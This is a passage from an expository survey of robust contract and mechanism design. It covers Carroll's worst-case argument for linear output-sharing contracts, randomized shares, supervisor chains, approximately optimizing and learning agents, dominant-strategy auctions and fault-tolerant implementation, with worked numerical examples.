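The derivative with respect to α is c/α² − E[y], which is zero at α = √(c/E[y]). Substituting this share gives a guarantee of E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]), or (√E[y] − √c)². In the example, the best share is √(25/100) = 1/2 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25, a third of the known surplus. A principal who knows several actions computes √E[y] − √c for each and uses the best share for the action with the largest value.

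The guarantee falls sharply as the cost of the work rises. If the cost were 4 instead of 25, the best share would be 1/5 and would guarantee 64 out of a surplus of 96. If the cost were 64, the best share would be 4/5 and would guarantee only 4 out of 36.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proves this by starting from any contract w and constructing a linear one with at least as good a guarantee. The proof uses a plot of the payment w(y) against output y. The average output and average payment from any action give a point in the convex hull of the plot, the region inside a rubber band stretched around it. The agent can net U from its known actions, so it never takes an action that pays less than U on average. But an unknown action may be free and may produce any distribution of output, so the agent might end up at almost any point of the region above height U. The principal's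 worst point, Q, is normally where the horizontal line at height U meets the left edge of the region, because output is lowest there for that payment.

Some straight line, αy + β, touches the region at Q and has the whole region on or below it. Used as a contract, this line pays at least as much as w for every output, so the agent can still net at least U. The principal's profit under this contract rises in a straight line with the agent's pay, so average pay of at least U means a profit of at least the profit at Q. The new contract therefore guarantees the principal at least as much as w does. The constant β is the payment for zero output, so it is not negative. Dropping it saves the principal β without changing the agent's choice, so the linear contract αy does at least as well as w.

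In the earlier example with three results, worth 0, 1 and 7, the tuned contract (0, 0, 3) lets the agent net 0.5 from its known actions. The worst unknown action is free and produces the result worth 7 with a probability of just over 1/6, which leaves the principal with 7/6 − 1/2, or about 0.67. Replacing the contract with the line through this worst point gives the agent a 3/7 share of the output, so the payments become (0, 0.43, 3). Because the agent now also earns something for the middle result, it can net 0.71 from its known actions, and the principal's guarantee rises to 0.95. The best share, √(2/6) or about 0.58, raises the guarantee to 1.07. However, if the agent has only the three known actions, the principal keeps 2.54 with that share, compared with 3.5 under the tuned contract.

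The theorem allows for another contract with an equally good guarantee. Carroll rules this out when every known action except doing nothing can produce every level of output.

### More knowledge, outside offers and menus

The worst action in the running example produces 50 at no cost, which may be unrealistic. Carroll also considers a principal who knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. A linear contract is still best if this minimum is a convex function of expected output. Suppose an expected output of y costs at least y²/500, so producing 50 costs at least 5. With a share of 1/2, the worst action now produces about 69 instead of 50, and the principal's guarantee rises from 25 to 34.5.

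Sometimes the minimum cost depends on more than average output. For example, producing exactly 100 every time may cost more than producing 0 or 200 at random. The best contract can then depend on the square of output as well as on output itself. More generally, the best contract is a fixed payment plus a fixed rate for each observed quantity that affects the minimum cost. A principal who knows more about costs may therefore have good reason not to use a simple share of output.

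An agent with a good alternative may refuse a share of 1/2. Suppose the agent expects to net 25 from this share but needs 35 to accept. The principal could add a flat fee of 10, which would reduce the guarantee to 15. Raising the share to 0.6 would also give the agent 35, but would reduce the guarantee only to 23.3, because a larger share makes the agent care more about output. Carroll shows that the best contract still has no flat fee.

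A menu does not help either. For any menu, let w₀ be the contract the agent picks when it has only the known actions. Suppose that, under w₀ alone, some extra action would leave the principal with less than the menu guarantees. If offered the whole menu, the agent would still take that action, and would pick a contract that pays at least as much for it as w₀ does. The principal would then get no more than under w₀, and so less than the menu guarantees, which is impossible. Therefore w₀ alone guarantees at least as much as the menu.

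### Drawing the share at random

A free action that produces 50 is the worst case for a share of 1/2, but not for every contract. A principal who knew about it could pay nothing. The agent would then be indifferent between its free actions and, by assumption, would take the productive one, so the principal would keep 50. Carroll proves that, whatever actions the agent has, a principal who knew them could earn more than the best fixed share guarantees. This suggests that the principal might gain by being unpredictable.

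*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that the principal gains by choosing the agent's share at random whenever the best fixed share is above zero. Suppose the principal tosses a coin to choose between shares of 0.5 and 0.4, and tells the agent the result before the work starts. The best fixed share, 0.5, guarantees the principal 25, because the agent may have a free action that produces 50. A fixed share of 0.4 guarantees only 22.5, because the agent may have a free action that produces 37.5. These guarantees average 23.75, but the two worst cases cannot both happen, since an agent with both free actions would take the one that produces 50 whichever share it was given. The worst case for the coin toss is the free action that produces 50, of which the principal keeps 25 or 30, so the coin toss guarantees an average of 27.5.

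Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, found the best random contract, which is again a share of output. The principal draws the share from between 0 and some highest value h, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α). Let e(α) be the agent's average output when its share is α. At a share of zero the agent nets nothing, and a small increase in the share is worth e(α) to it per unit of increase. At the highest share, its net gain is therefore the integral of e(α) from 0 to h. Since the agent can always take the known action, this integral must be at least 100h − 25. The principal keeps (1 − α)e(α) at each share. The density cancels the factor 1 − α, so the principal's average payoff is the same integral divided by −ln(1 − h), and the guarantee is

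(100h − 25)/(−ln(1 − h)).

This reaches its maximum of about 38.2 at h ≈ 0.62. Peng and Tang also construct a set of actions against which no contract, random or not, earns more. The ratio of the best random contract's guarantee to the best fixed share's grows without limit as the cost of the work approaches the output. With a cost of 90 instead of 25, the best fixed share guarantees 0.26 and the best random contract about 2.

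The calculation assumes that the actions available to the agent do not depend on the draw. Peng and Tang note that randomizing gains nothing if the worst case can adapt to the share. Kambhampati concludes that the choice between fixed and random contracts depends on when the principal thinks the uncertainty is resolved. The calculation's assumption suits an agent whose abilities are fixed before it sees the contract, but not one that looks for shortcuts once it knows its share. It may also be hard to persuade an agent to accept a random share, since about 30 percent of the draws in the example are below 1/4, too low to cover the cost of the known action.

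Peng and Tang extend their method to teams, for which Dai and Toikka had already shown that the best fixed contracts are linear. Each member receives a share of the team's output but bears only its own cost, and the best guarantee from fixed shares becomes (√E[y] − Σ√c)², where the sum is over the members' costs. Suppose two agents each bear a cost of 12.5, so that the total is still 25. The best fixed shares are then about 0.35 each, and the guarantee falls from 25 to 8.6. Random shares raise it to about 18.7. Dividing a job between people can therefore greatly reduce the principal's guarantee, even if the total cost of the work stays the same.

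### Other gaps in knowledge that lead to a share

Worst-case reasoning about agents is older than Carroll's theorem. Novikov traces it in the Soviet literature to Yu. B. Germeier, who in 1971 published a theorem on the best result a leader can guarantee by announcing a response to each choice a follower might make. In the Western literature, the earliest contracting model of this type apparently appeared in a 1978 paper by Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro, according to Carroll's survey. In their model, the principal knows that the agent's cost rises with the square of output but does not know how fast.

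This cost is ky²/2, where y is output and k is unknown to the principal. An agent with a share α produces until its marginal cost ky equals α, so its output is α/k and the principal keeps α(1 − α)/k. A principal who knew k could get the whole surplus, 1/(2k). This surplus approaches zero as k grows, so the principal cannot guarantee any fixed positive profit. Hurwicz and Shapiro instead studied the ratio of the principal's actual payoff to the fully informed one. For a linear contract, this ratio is 2α(1 − α) for every k. It is largest at a share of 1/2, where the principal gets half of the fully informed payoff. They proved that no other contract guarantees a better ratio. The share in the running example is also 1/2, but only because the cost there happens to be a quarter of the output.

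A principal may also know every action, its cost and its average output, but not how output varies around the average. Dütting and colleagues proved that a linear contract has the best guarantee here too. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose output lies between 0 and some maximum M, and let w be any contract. Any average in that range can come from a gamble with only two results, 0 and M. If every action is such a gamble, only the payments w(0) and w(M) matter, and a straight-line contract through those two payments earns the principal exactly what w does. The straight-line contract's average payment depends only on average output, so it earns the principal the same under every distribution with the known averages. The guarantee of w therefore cannot be higher than the straight-line contract's. As before, the principal can then drop the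 payment for zero output, which leaves a linear contract.

This kind of ignorance lowers the principal's guarantee much less than not knowing all the agent's actions. In the example with three results, a linear contract can guarantee 3 if the principal knows the actions' average outputs (0, 4 and 6) and costs (0, 1 and 2). The guarantee was only 1.07 when the agent might have other actions. The tuned contract (0, 0, 3) guarantees 2.29 when the principal knows only the averages, because the agent may then prefer action 2.

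Zuo extends the result to agents with several tasks and to agents who work for several principals. In a team whose members are themselves unsure how output varies, if even one member has a nonlinear contract, the only equilibrium that holds under every possible distribution is one in which nobody makes any effort.

Dütting and colleagues also ask how much a principal who knows everything can lose by using a linear contract. Suppose the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, it keeps 5/3. Under a linear contract, it must give the agent a 2/3 share to get an output of 3, which leaves it with 1, the same as if it paid nothing. The best contract here earns 5/3 times as much as the best linear one.

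With n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear contract. The worst possible ratio also grows only with the logarithm of the spread between the highest and lowest expected rewards, or between the highest and lowest costs. Having few results doesn't limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three. A linear contract can therefore be very far from the best only if the agent has many actions, with hugely different costs and hugely different expected rewards. Dütting and colleagues think that few of the standard applications have all of these features. But even in quite small problems, the best linear contract may earn only a half or a third as much as the best contract, which few businesses would consider a small loss.

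### When the guarantee disappears

Carroll's argument relies on costs being at least zero. This fails if the agent likes doing something that harms the principal. Suppose an unknown action can bring the agent a private benefit of up to b, for example through theft. The agent will then accept less pay than before in return for that benefit, and the calculation changes as if every cost were higher by b. The best share becomes √((c + b)/E[y]) and the guarantee becomes (√E[y] − √(c + b))². In the running example:

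| Largest possible private benefit | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 39 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 75 or more | none | 0 |

As the possible benefit tempting the agent grows, the principal at first pays the agent a larger share of the output. Once that benefit is as large as the known surplus, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore says the model does not suit an agent that might steal all the output.

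The guarantee also assumes that the principal pays for what it values. If the agent can add 200 to the recorded output without producing anything, a share of 1/2 pays it 100 for doing so, which gives it a reason to falsify the record even if it doesn't enjoy deception. The linear contract's guarantee therefore covers unknown ways of producing real output, but not unknown ways of falsifying the measure.

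Limited liability matters because without it the principal could sell the project to the agent, here for 75. The agent would break even on average with the known action and keep the gain from any better one. The principal would get the whole known surplus for certain, and Kambhampati points out that randomizing cannot improve on this. But the agent would have to be able to lose 75 if the output is 0.

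Many real agents can bear a small loss but not a large one. Carroll shows that if the lowest allowed payment is a fixed amount other than zero, the best contract is that amount plus a share of output. An agent that could afford to lose 10 would pay a deposit of 10 and receive half the output. It would still expect to net 15 from the known action, and the principal's guarantee would rise from 25 to 35.

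### Whether the worst case is the right test

Carroll's worst case needs only one unknown action. If the agent has at most one action beyond the known ones, every contract has the same guarantee as before, and the same linear contract is best. This is Carroll's reply to critics, who often say that the worst case is far-fetched because it allows the agent an enormous range of hidden options. The unknown action must still be free to take almost any form. If the principal could be sure that it resembled a known action, the result would no longer hold.

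This reply addresses how many hidden actions there are, but not how likely they are. The table below gives the principal's average payoff in the running example for three possible agents. The first has only the known action, the second can also produce 5 for free, and the third can also produce slightly more than 50 for free.

| Contract | Known action only | Can also produce 5 for free | Can also produce just over 50 for free | Guarantee |
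|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1/4 | 75 | 3.75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Share of 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Coin toss between 0.4 and 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Best random share | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The share of 1/4 fails when the agent can do the job badly for free. Such an agent is plausible, so the principal has a strong reason to avoid that contract even without the worst-case criterion. The case for the best random share is weaker, because that share earns less than a fixed share of 1/2 unless the probability that the agent can produce 50 for free is above about 47 percent. A principal might reasonably doubt that such a convenient shortcut exists. The coin toss does better than the fixed share of 1/2 against all three agents, so it seems the more attractive way to randomize.

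People who cannot write down their problem precisely may settle for a contract that works reasonably well under a range of rough descriptions of it, and sharing output does so with very little information. Carroll does not claim that employers calculate guarantees. But this does not justify assuming, as some economists do, that the principal knows all the agent's actions and then allowing only linear contracts for convenience. Carroll warns that the best share under full knowledge is generally not the share with the best guarantee. In the example, the best share under full knowledge is 1/4, while the share with the best guarantee is 1/2.

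Seeking robustness does not always lead to a simple contract. Carroll's survey points out that people often make real contracts, such as software licenses, robust by listing many contingencies. It also suggests that theorists may publish mainly the robust models that have simple answers, which would make robustness and simplicity look more closely connected than they are.

In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du (2025) defend worst-case analysis on different grounds, mostly for auctions and similar problems with several participants. They argue that the hardest environments for a designer tend to be simple, because complicated private information gives the designer more to exploit. For example, a seller can offer bidders bets on what the others know. Rules designed for a hard environment should therefore also be simple, and should keep working when circumstances change.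 They discuss an objection by Tilman Börgers, who asks why the designer should not offer richer rules that let the participants' choices reveal which environment they are in. Brooks and Du answer that nobody could play such a complicated game as intended, but admit they have no general definition of simplicity. Börgers's objection also has some force against a single linear contract, because a menu of contracts cannot raise the guarantee but might still earn more when the worst does not happen.

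A guarantee can also be fragile, because it holds only for the possibilities the principal has allowed for. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) test whether guarantees from the literature still nearly hold just outside those possibilities, and find that many do not. Suppose a seller knows only that the median buyer values a good at 10. A price of 10 sells to at least half the buyers, so it guarantees an average of 5 per buyer, the best possible guarantee. If the median is really 9.99, nobody may buy. Ball and Kattwinkel find similar failures in published solutions for persuading an audience and for choosing among projects that an agent proposes. They trace the failures to rules that fit one extreme worst case exactly, which makes the rules simple but fragile.

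Linear contracts pass this test as long as the share is above zero. If the known action really costs 26 instead of 25, a share of 1/2 guarantees 24 instead of 25. A small error causes only a small loss because the guarantee depends on what the agent can net from its known actions, which changes gradually with their costs and results. This is an advantage over the tuned contract (0, 0, 3), which lost 29 percent of its payoff when one cost was 5 percent too low.

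Ball and Kattwinkel describe a close relative of Carroll's model, by Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, in which the agent can try several options one after another and submit the best result. The principal can then guarantee the whole known surplus, 75 in the running example, with a contract that pays nothing until output passes a threshold. But this guarantee is much more fragile than the one in Carroll's model. If the known option costs 25.01 and the agent has no other, the agent will not try it and the principal gets nothing.

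Ball and Kattwinkel's remedy is to widen the range of possibilities by a margin for error and then find the best contract again. This matters most when the principal believes that the agent will work for nothing. Suppose the only known productive action brings in 60 and appears to be free. Paying nothing guarantees 60 if the action is free, but if it costs the agent 0.01, the agent may do nothing. A principal who allows for a cost of up to 0.01 would offer a share of about 1.3 percent, which guarantees 58.5.

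## Agents whose beliefs and reasoning are unknown

Carroll's guarantee for contracts that pay the agent a share of output still assumes that the agent is a single decision maker who knows every available action and always takes the best one. A company that buys software often doesn't know whether its supplier fits that description. The person who signs the contract may not write the code, and the programmer may misjudge what the contract rewards.

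Walton and Carroll therefore leave the other party's inner workings out of the model. For each contract w, the principal lists every probability distribution of output that the other party might produce in response. The guarantee of w is the lowest expected profit under any distribution on its list. If the lists satisfy two conditions, Richness and Responsiveness, no contract guarantees more than linear contracts can.

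Richness means that if the list includes some distribution of output, it also includes every other distribution with the same average output and an average payment at least as high. Suppose a contract pays 20 for an output of 100 and nothing for any other output. If the other party might produce exactly 50 every time, which earns it nothing, then it might also produce 0 or 100 with equal probability, which earns it an average payment of 10.

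Responsiveness limits how the list can change when the contract changes from w to w′. If w′ pays at least as much as w for every distribution on the old list, and no more than w for some distribution that was not on it, then that distribution must stay off the new list. The agent has no reason to switch to a distribution that pays no better than before when every distribution it might have chosen under w pays at least as well as before.

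The proof turns any contract w with a positive guarantee into a linear one that guarantees at least as much:

1. Find the worst response to w, and let λ be its average payment divided by its average output. No other response on the list has a higher ratio. If one did, mixing it with zero output would give the same average output as the worst response for a higher payment. Richness would put that mixture on the list, and it would be worse for the principal than the worst response.
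2. Offer the share λ instead. Everything on the old list now pays at least as much as before.
3. Take any average output below that of the worst response. Mixing the worst response with zero output can produce it. This mixture was not on the old list, because it would have left the principal with less than the guarantee, and the share λ pays no more for it than w did. By Responsiveness it stays off the new list. By Richness, so does every other distribution with the same average output, since a linear contract pays the same for all of them.
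4. Average output therefore cannot fall, and the principal keeps at least as much as under w.

Neither condition is enough alone. An agent whose few actions are all known satisfies Responsiveness but not Richness, and with such an agent the tuned contract (0, 0, 3) earned 3.5 while the best linear contract earned 3. Richness alone does not restrict how responses change when the contract changes. A single agent with unknown actions satisfies both conditions, so Carroll's original theorem follows as a special case.

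Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. Suppose Richness holds in a slightly stronger form, but Responsiveness fails between two contracts that are not obviously bad. Then, for some way of valuing the possible results, a nonlinear contract guarantees the principal more than any linear one. Experiments can test Responsiveness because it is a claim about behavior, and it is easier to try many contracts on a language model than on a firm.

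### A supervisor between the principal and the agent

Walton and Carroll apply the conditions to a chain in which the principal pays a supervisor according to output, and the supervisor pays an agent according to output. The supervisor produces nothing. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions and allows for any others. The result depends on how much the supervisor knows.

Suppose first that the supervisor knows all the agent's actions and maximizes expected profit. Linear contracts are still best for the principal, but they guarantee much less than they would without a supervisor. In the running example, the known action brings in 100 and costs the agent 25. Suppose it produces exactly 100 every time, the principal offers a share of 1/2, and the agent also has a free action that produces 100 with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise nothing. An agent who dealt directly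 with the principal would choose the known action, because it nets 25 and the free one nets 20 on average. A supervisor who wants the known action must pay the agent about 41.7 for an output of 100, because the agent would prefer the free action if the payment were smaller. That leaves the supervisor with 8.3. If the supervisor pays the agent nothing, the agent takes the free action, and the supervisor keeps 20 on average. The principal then also gets 20 on average, instead of 50.

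In the second chain, the supervisor may know more actions than the principal, but suspects there are others and chooses the contract with the best guarantee. Linear contracts are best here too. For a known action with expected output E[y] and cost c, the best share is the cube root of c/E[y], and the principal's guarantee is (∛E[y] − ∛c)³. The table applies Walton and Carroll's formulas to the running example.

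| Who receives the principal's contract | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.50 | 25 |
| A supervisor who knows all the agent's actions | 0.57 | 9.7 |
| A supervisor who may know more than the principal and plans for the worst | 0.63 | 5.1 |

In the third chain, the supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows and also plans for the worst. A linear contract is not always best in this case. Walton and Carroll's example has two known productive actions. One produces 105 at a cost of 50, and the other produces 75 at a cost of 32. The best linear contract gives the supervisor 2/3 of output, which is 70 when output is 105 and 50 when it is 75. A supervisor planning for the worst compares √70 − √50, about 1.30, with √50 − √32, about 1.41, and so designs the agent's pay around the cheaper action. The agent gets 80 percent of what the supervisor receives and can net 8 from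 that action. Its expected pay is therefore at least 8, so the supervisor receives at least 10 and output is at least 15. The principal keeps a third of output, which is at least 5.

Now suppose the principal pays 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output. The supervisor can no longer earn anything from the cheaper action, so it passes on about 85 percent of what it receives to encourage the expensive one. By the same reasoning, an output of 105 must have a probability of at least 15.5 percent, and the principal's guarantee rises to 5.42.

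Responsiveness fails in this example. An action that produces 105 with a probability of 15 percent, and otherwise nothing, earns the supervisor 10.5 under either contract. The agent might take it under the linear contract but not under the other, even though the linear contract pays at least as much for every output. Paying for an output of 75 makes the supervisor offer the agent weaker incentives.

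The principal gains only 8 percent from the nonlinear contract, and only if it is certain that the supervisor knows nothing more than the principal. If the supervisor might know even one more action, which could be anything, a linear contract is best again. Walton and Carroll also acknowledge two strong assumptions. The first is limited liability, which is less natural between firms than between a firm and a person. Without it, the principal would do best to sell the project. The other, which applies to the second and third chains, is that supervisors actually plan for the worst. This is a prediction about how people behave, whereas the principal can use a guarantee just to evaluate a contract.

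### Agents that optimize only roughly

A single agent may also fail to find its best action. Suppose its expected payment minus cost can fall short of the best available by up to ε. Let U again be the most it can net from a known action under a share α. It then nets at least U − ε instead of U. The rest of the earlier derivation is unchanged, so the principal's guarantee is

(1 − α)/α × (U − ε).

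In the running example, a share of 1/2 gives U = 25, so an ε of 5 lowers the guarantee from 25 to 20. The worst case is now a zero-cost action that produces 40, of which the agent gets 20. Allowing for ε has the same effect as adding ε to the cost of the known action, so the best share rises to √(30/100), or about 0.55, which guarantees 20.5. Smaller shares are less safe. A share of 0.3 guarantees 11.7 if the agent optimizes exactly, but nothing if ε is 5.

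The principal can lose much more under a contract that relies on the agent's exact indifference. Under (0, 0, 3), an agent willing to accept even slightly less than its best payoff may take action 2, and one willing to accept slightly more than 0.5 less may do nothing. The next table shows what the principal can count on if the agent has only the three known actions.

| Agent may fall short by | (0, 0, 3) | Share of 0.58 | Best contract for that shortfall |
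|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.54 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.54 | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.69 | 2.75 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.44 |

At a shortfall of 0.3, (0, 0, 3) does better than a share of output, so a share is not always the safer choice. The last column shows how much the principal gains from knowing roughly how sloppy the agent may be. At a shortfall of 0.6, the best contract is (0, 0, 3.12), which costs slightly more than (0, 0, 3) but prevents the agent from idling.

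Bacchiocchi and colleagues found a fast algorithm for computing such contracts, although the corresponding problem in general leader-follower games is NP-hard even to approximate. The algorithm takes each pair of an intended action and a worst tolerated action, solves a few linear programs for that pair, and keeps the best result. They also show that the principal cannot secure more than the total surplus minus the tolerated shortfall. The agent must be able to net at least the tolerated shortfall, since otherwise doing nothing would be close enough to its best.

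### Agents that learn from experience

Many agents learn by trial and error which actions earn them the most. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that such an agent can be treated as one that approximately optimizes. The agent's regret is how far its total payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. If the principal offers the same contract in every round, an agent with an average regret of r per round behaves on average like one whose payoff is r below the best it could get.

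The principal can lose more when the agent comes close to its best payoff only on average, rather than in every round. Under (0, 0, 3.3), the agent nets 0.75 from action 3 and 0.65 from action 2. If it always comes within 0.05 of its best, it takes action 3 every time and the principal keeps 3.25. If it comes within 0.05 only on average, it may take action 2 half the time, and the principal's average falls to 2.8. In general, an agent with an average shortfall of r may make an error of size √r in a fraction √r of the rounds, and each of those errors may greatly reduce the principal's payoff.

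Lin and Chen's lower bound on the principal's payoff therefore contains a square root. Let V be what the principal would earn from the best contract if the agent optimized exactly, and let R be the largest expected reward. Assume that for every action some contract makes it better for the agent than any other action by at least G. The principal can then earn at least

V − (4R/√G)√r

on average, using one fixed contract and knowing only a limit on the agent's regret. The bound can be weak. With R = 1, G = 1/4 and r = 0.01, it allows a loss of 0.8. It also improves slowly. The regret of standard learning methods grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the permitted loss takes 16 times as many rounds.

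The guarantee for a fixed share of output doesn't involve the square root, because its derivation uses only averages. With a share of 1/2 in the running example, an average regret of 5 lowers the principal's guaranteed average from 25 to 20, however the agent spreads its errors over the rounds.

A principal who changes the contract over time can exploit some learners. Many common learning methods favor whichever action would have earned the most so far. Suppose such an agent does the three-action job for 300 rounds. For the first 200, the principal pays slightly more than 3 for the result worth 7, and the agent takes action 3. The principal then stops paying. By then, action 2 would have earned the agent about 100 in total, and each further round reduces this total by only 1, so the agent switches to action 2 and works without pay until the end. The principal earns about 3.67 per round, more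 than the 3.5 from the best fixed contract, and the agent ends up with almost nothing.

The agent has hardly any regret in the ordinary sense, since no single action would have earned it much more over the 300 rounds. But it would have done better by idling in the 100 rounds in which it took action 2. An agent has no swap regret if, for each action it has used, no replacement would have earned noticeably more in the rounds where it used that action. Lin and Chen prove that the principal cannot earn more than V + (R/G)r against an agent whose average swap regret is r, even if the principal changes the contract and knows how the agent learns. With the numbers above, the principal can earn at most 0.04 more than V. This bound does not extend to agents with private information, whom a principal can sometimes exploit even if they have no swap regret.

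Wrong beliefs about the facts have a similar effect to rough optimization. If the agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and its probabilities are off by at most 2 percentage points in total, it misjudges each action's expected payoff by at most 0.02. The action it chooses then has an expected payoff within 0.04 of the best available.

### Instructions that work whatever the agents believe

When several agents take part, each one's best choice may also depend on what it believes about the others. Suppose a householder asks two contractors for sealed bids and hires the lower bidder at the price it bid. A contractor whose cost is 60 should bid 80 if it thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100, but 70 if it thinks the range is 60 to 80. The householder cannot predict the bids without knowing these beliefs.

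A second-price auction removes the problem. The contractor who asks for less still gets the job, but is paid the price the other one asked. Suppose a contractor's cost is 60. Asking 70 instead changes the result only if the rival asks between 60 and 70, and then the contractor loses a profitable job. If the contractor asks 50, the result changes only when the rival asks between 50 and 60, and the contractor then wins a job that pays less than it costs. Asking 60 is therefore best whatever the rival does, which economists call a dominant strategy. As Börgers and Li (2018) point out, an agent with a dominant strategy need not think about the other agents' motives or even their rationality. In the more familiar version, a seller sells a good to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, and each bidder does best to bid what the good is worth to them.

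A seller who ignores buyers' beliefs can earn less. Carroll's survey describes two buyers who each have a value between 0 and 1. Half the time their values are identical, and half the time they are independent. The seller can charge the higher bidder its full bid and also require both buyers to accept a side bet, in which each receives 1 if the two bids are identical and pays 1 if they differ. If the other buyer bids honestly, a buyer who bids below its value is certain to lose the bet, so it does best to bid honestly too. The seller earns the higher value, which averages 0.58, compared with 0.42 from a second-price auction without a minimum price. But if the buyers think their values are identical only 45 percent of the time, each expects to lose 0.1 on the bet and stays away, so the seller earns nothing, while the second-price auction would still earn 0.42.

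Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, argue that mechanism design theory had assumed too much common knowledge among the participants and the designer. They show that a rule that works for all possible beliefs does not always have to be one in which each agent's best choice is independent of what the others know, but it does if the designer has exactly one acceptable outcome for each situation or can use payments without restriction.

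An example adapted from Carroll's survey, which took it from Bergemann and Morris, shows why. A manager is arranging a meeting between Ann and Ben. Ben prefers either mornings or evenings, and only he knows which. Ann may prefer the north room whatever the time. If not, she prefers the east room in the morning and the west room in the evening, but would rather have the north room than the east room in the evening or the west room in the morning. The manager wants to hold the meeting at Ben's preferred time, and in the north room only if Ann prefers it. If she doesn't, the manager is happy with either of the other rooms.

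Suppose the manager asks Ann and Ben what they prefer. To stop Ann from falsely claiming to prefer the north room, the manager must choose the east room for mornings and the west room for evenings. But if Ben prefers mornings and cares even more about getting the west room, he will claim to prefer evenings. The manager can avoid this by letting Ann choose the room and then letting Ben choose the time. Ben will choose the time he prefers, whichever room Ann picks. If Ann doesn't prefer the north room, she will pick east or west depending on which time she thinks Ben prefers. The outcome is acceptable whatever she believes.

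In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li study rules under which an agent needs a belief about the others' preferences but not about their beliefs. They find that in voting and in trade between a buyer and a seller, such rules can achieve more than rules with dominant strategies. A principal who only wants the agents' choices to be easy therefore need not insist on dominant strategies.

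### Whether a seller should ignore beliefs

In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2004) use a worst-case argument to defend auctions with dominant strategies. Their seller knows how the bidders' values are distributed, perhaps from earlier auctions, but knows nothing about what the bidders believe. An auction with dominant strategies earns the same expected revenue whatever they believe. The seller could instead run a more complicated auction and ask bidders about their beliefs. That auction may earn more under some beliefs, but Chung and Ely show that it cannot earn more under all of them.

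Chung and Ely's proof needs a condition on the distribution of values. With two bidders who each have either a low or a high value, the condition holds as long as each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. When the condition holds, Chung and Ely find one set of beliefs under which no auction earns more than the best one with dominant strategies. A seller who was convinced that the bidders held those beliefs would have no reason to use another auction, even without the worst-case criterion. If the condition fails, this justification can fail too. In one of their examples, whatever the seller thinks the bidders believe, some other auction has a higher expected revenue.

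Later work extends the defense. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) gives a condition that also covers choices other than the sale of a single good. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2021) allows one agent's information to affect how strongly a second agent prefers one option to another, as long as it doesn't change which option the second agent prefers.

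In *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), Tilman Börgers used side bets to object to Chung and Ely's defense of these mechanisms. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction with three bidders and, for a small commission, lets two of them bet with each other on whether the third will bid above 50. They accept the bet only if they disagree enough about the odds, and neither can affect its outcome by changing their own bid in the auction. The seller therefore never earns less than in the plain auction and earns more when the two accept the bet, but the worst-case criterion rates the two auctions equally.

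This objection seems right, for the same reason that a menu of contracts may be worth offering even though it cannot raise the guarantee. A seller may still have a separate reason to prefer the plain auction, which is easy to run and explain.

### Tolerating faulty agents

An agent with a dominant strategy has the same best choice even when other agents make mistakes, but those mistakes can still harm the principal. Suppose a contractor whose cost is 100 mistakenly bids 50 in the householder's second-price auction, and the next-lowest bid is 60. The contractor wins the job, is paid only 60, and may never finish it.

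Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, assumes that at most k agents are faulty, meaning that they fail to act in their own best interest. The principal and the non-faulty agents know k, but they don't know which agents are faulty, exactly how many there are or what they will do. Eliaz looks for rules under which each non-faulty agent's choice is best given the choices of the other non-faulty agents, regardless of who the faulty agents are and what they do.

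For example, suppose five inspectors all know whether a shipment is sound, but the principal doesn't. The principal could ask each of them and penalize everyone if their reports differ. Each inspector would then have a reason to tell the truth if the others did, but a single faulty report would get them all penalized. It works better to follow the majority. If at most one inspector is faulty and one sensible inspector lies, at least three of the five reports are still true, so no sensible inspector can change the result by lying. In general, the majority is still right with k faulty agents and one additional liar if there are at least 2k + 3 agents.

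The vote can also fail when each inspector expects all the others to call a bad shipment sound. None of them can then change the result by telling the truth, so they may all lie. Economists therefore often require every equilibrium of a rule to have an acceptable outcome. Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to k agents depart from the equilibrium. *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* (Doghmi and Ziad, 2007) extends this approach to agents with different information.

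Faults may matter less when there are many agents. *Fault tolerance in large games* proves that certain kinds of large games withstand some irrational behavior and collusion without special rules. But having many agents does not help much if they share a source of error. Five inspectors who learned from the same mistaken manual may all be faulty at once, and a rule that tolerates only one faulty inspector will then fail.

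## Limits on permitted actions when the agent's preferences are unknown

A company that opens shops in new towns may let a local manager, who knows the demand there, decide how much to invest. The manager may enjoy running a large shop and so want to spend more than the company would. A contract that ties pay to decisions might correct this, but many principals cannot use one. A legislature, for example, doesn't pay a committee more for a better bill. Such principals can still forbid some choices. The principal names a permitted set of actions, the agent observes the situation (the state), and the agent then takes any action in the set. A larger set lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also lets it follow its own preferences. Bengt Holmstrom introduced this problem in 1977.

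### A cap for an agent with a known bias

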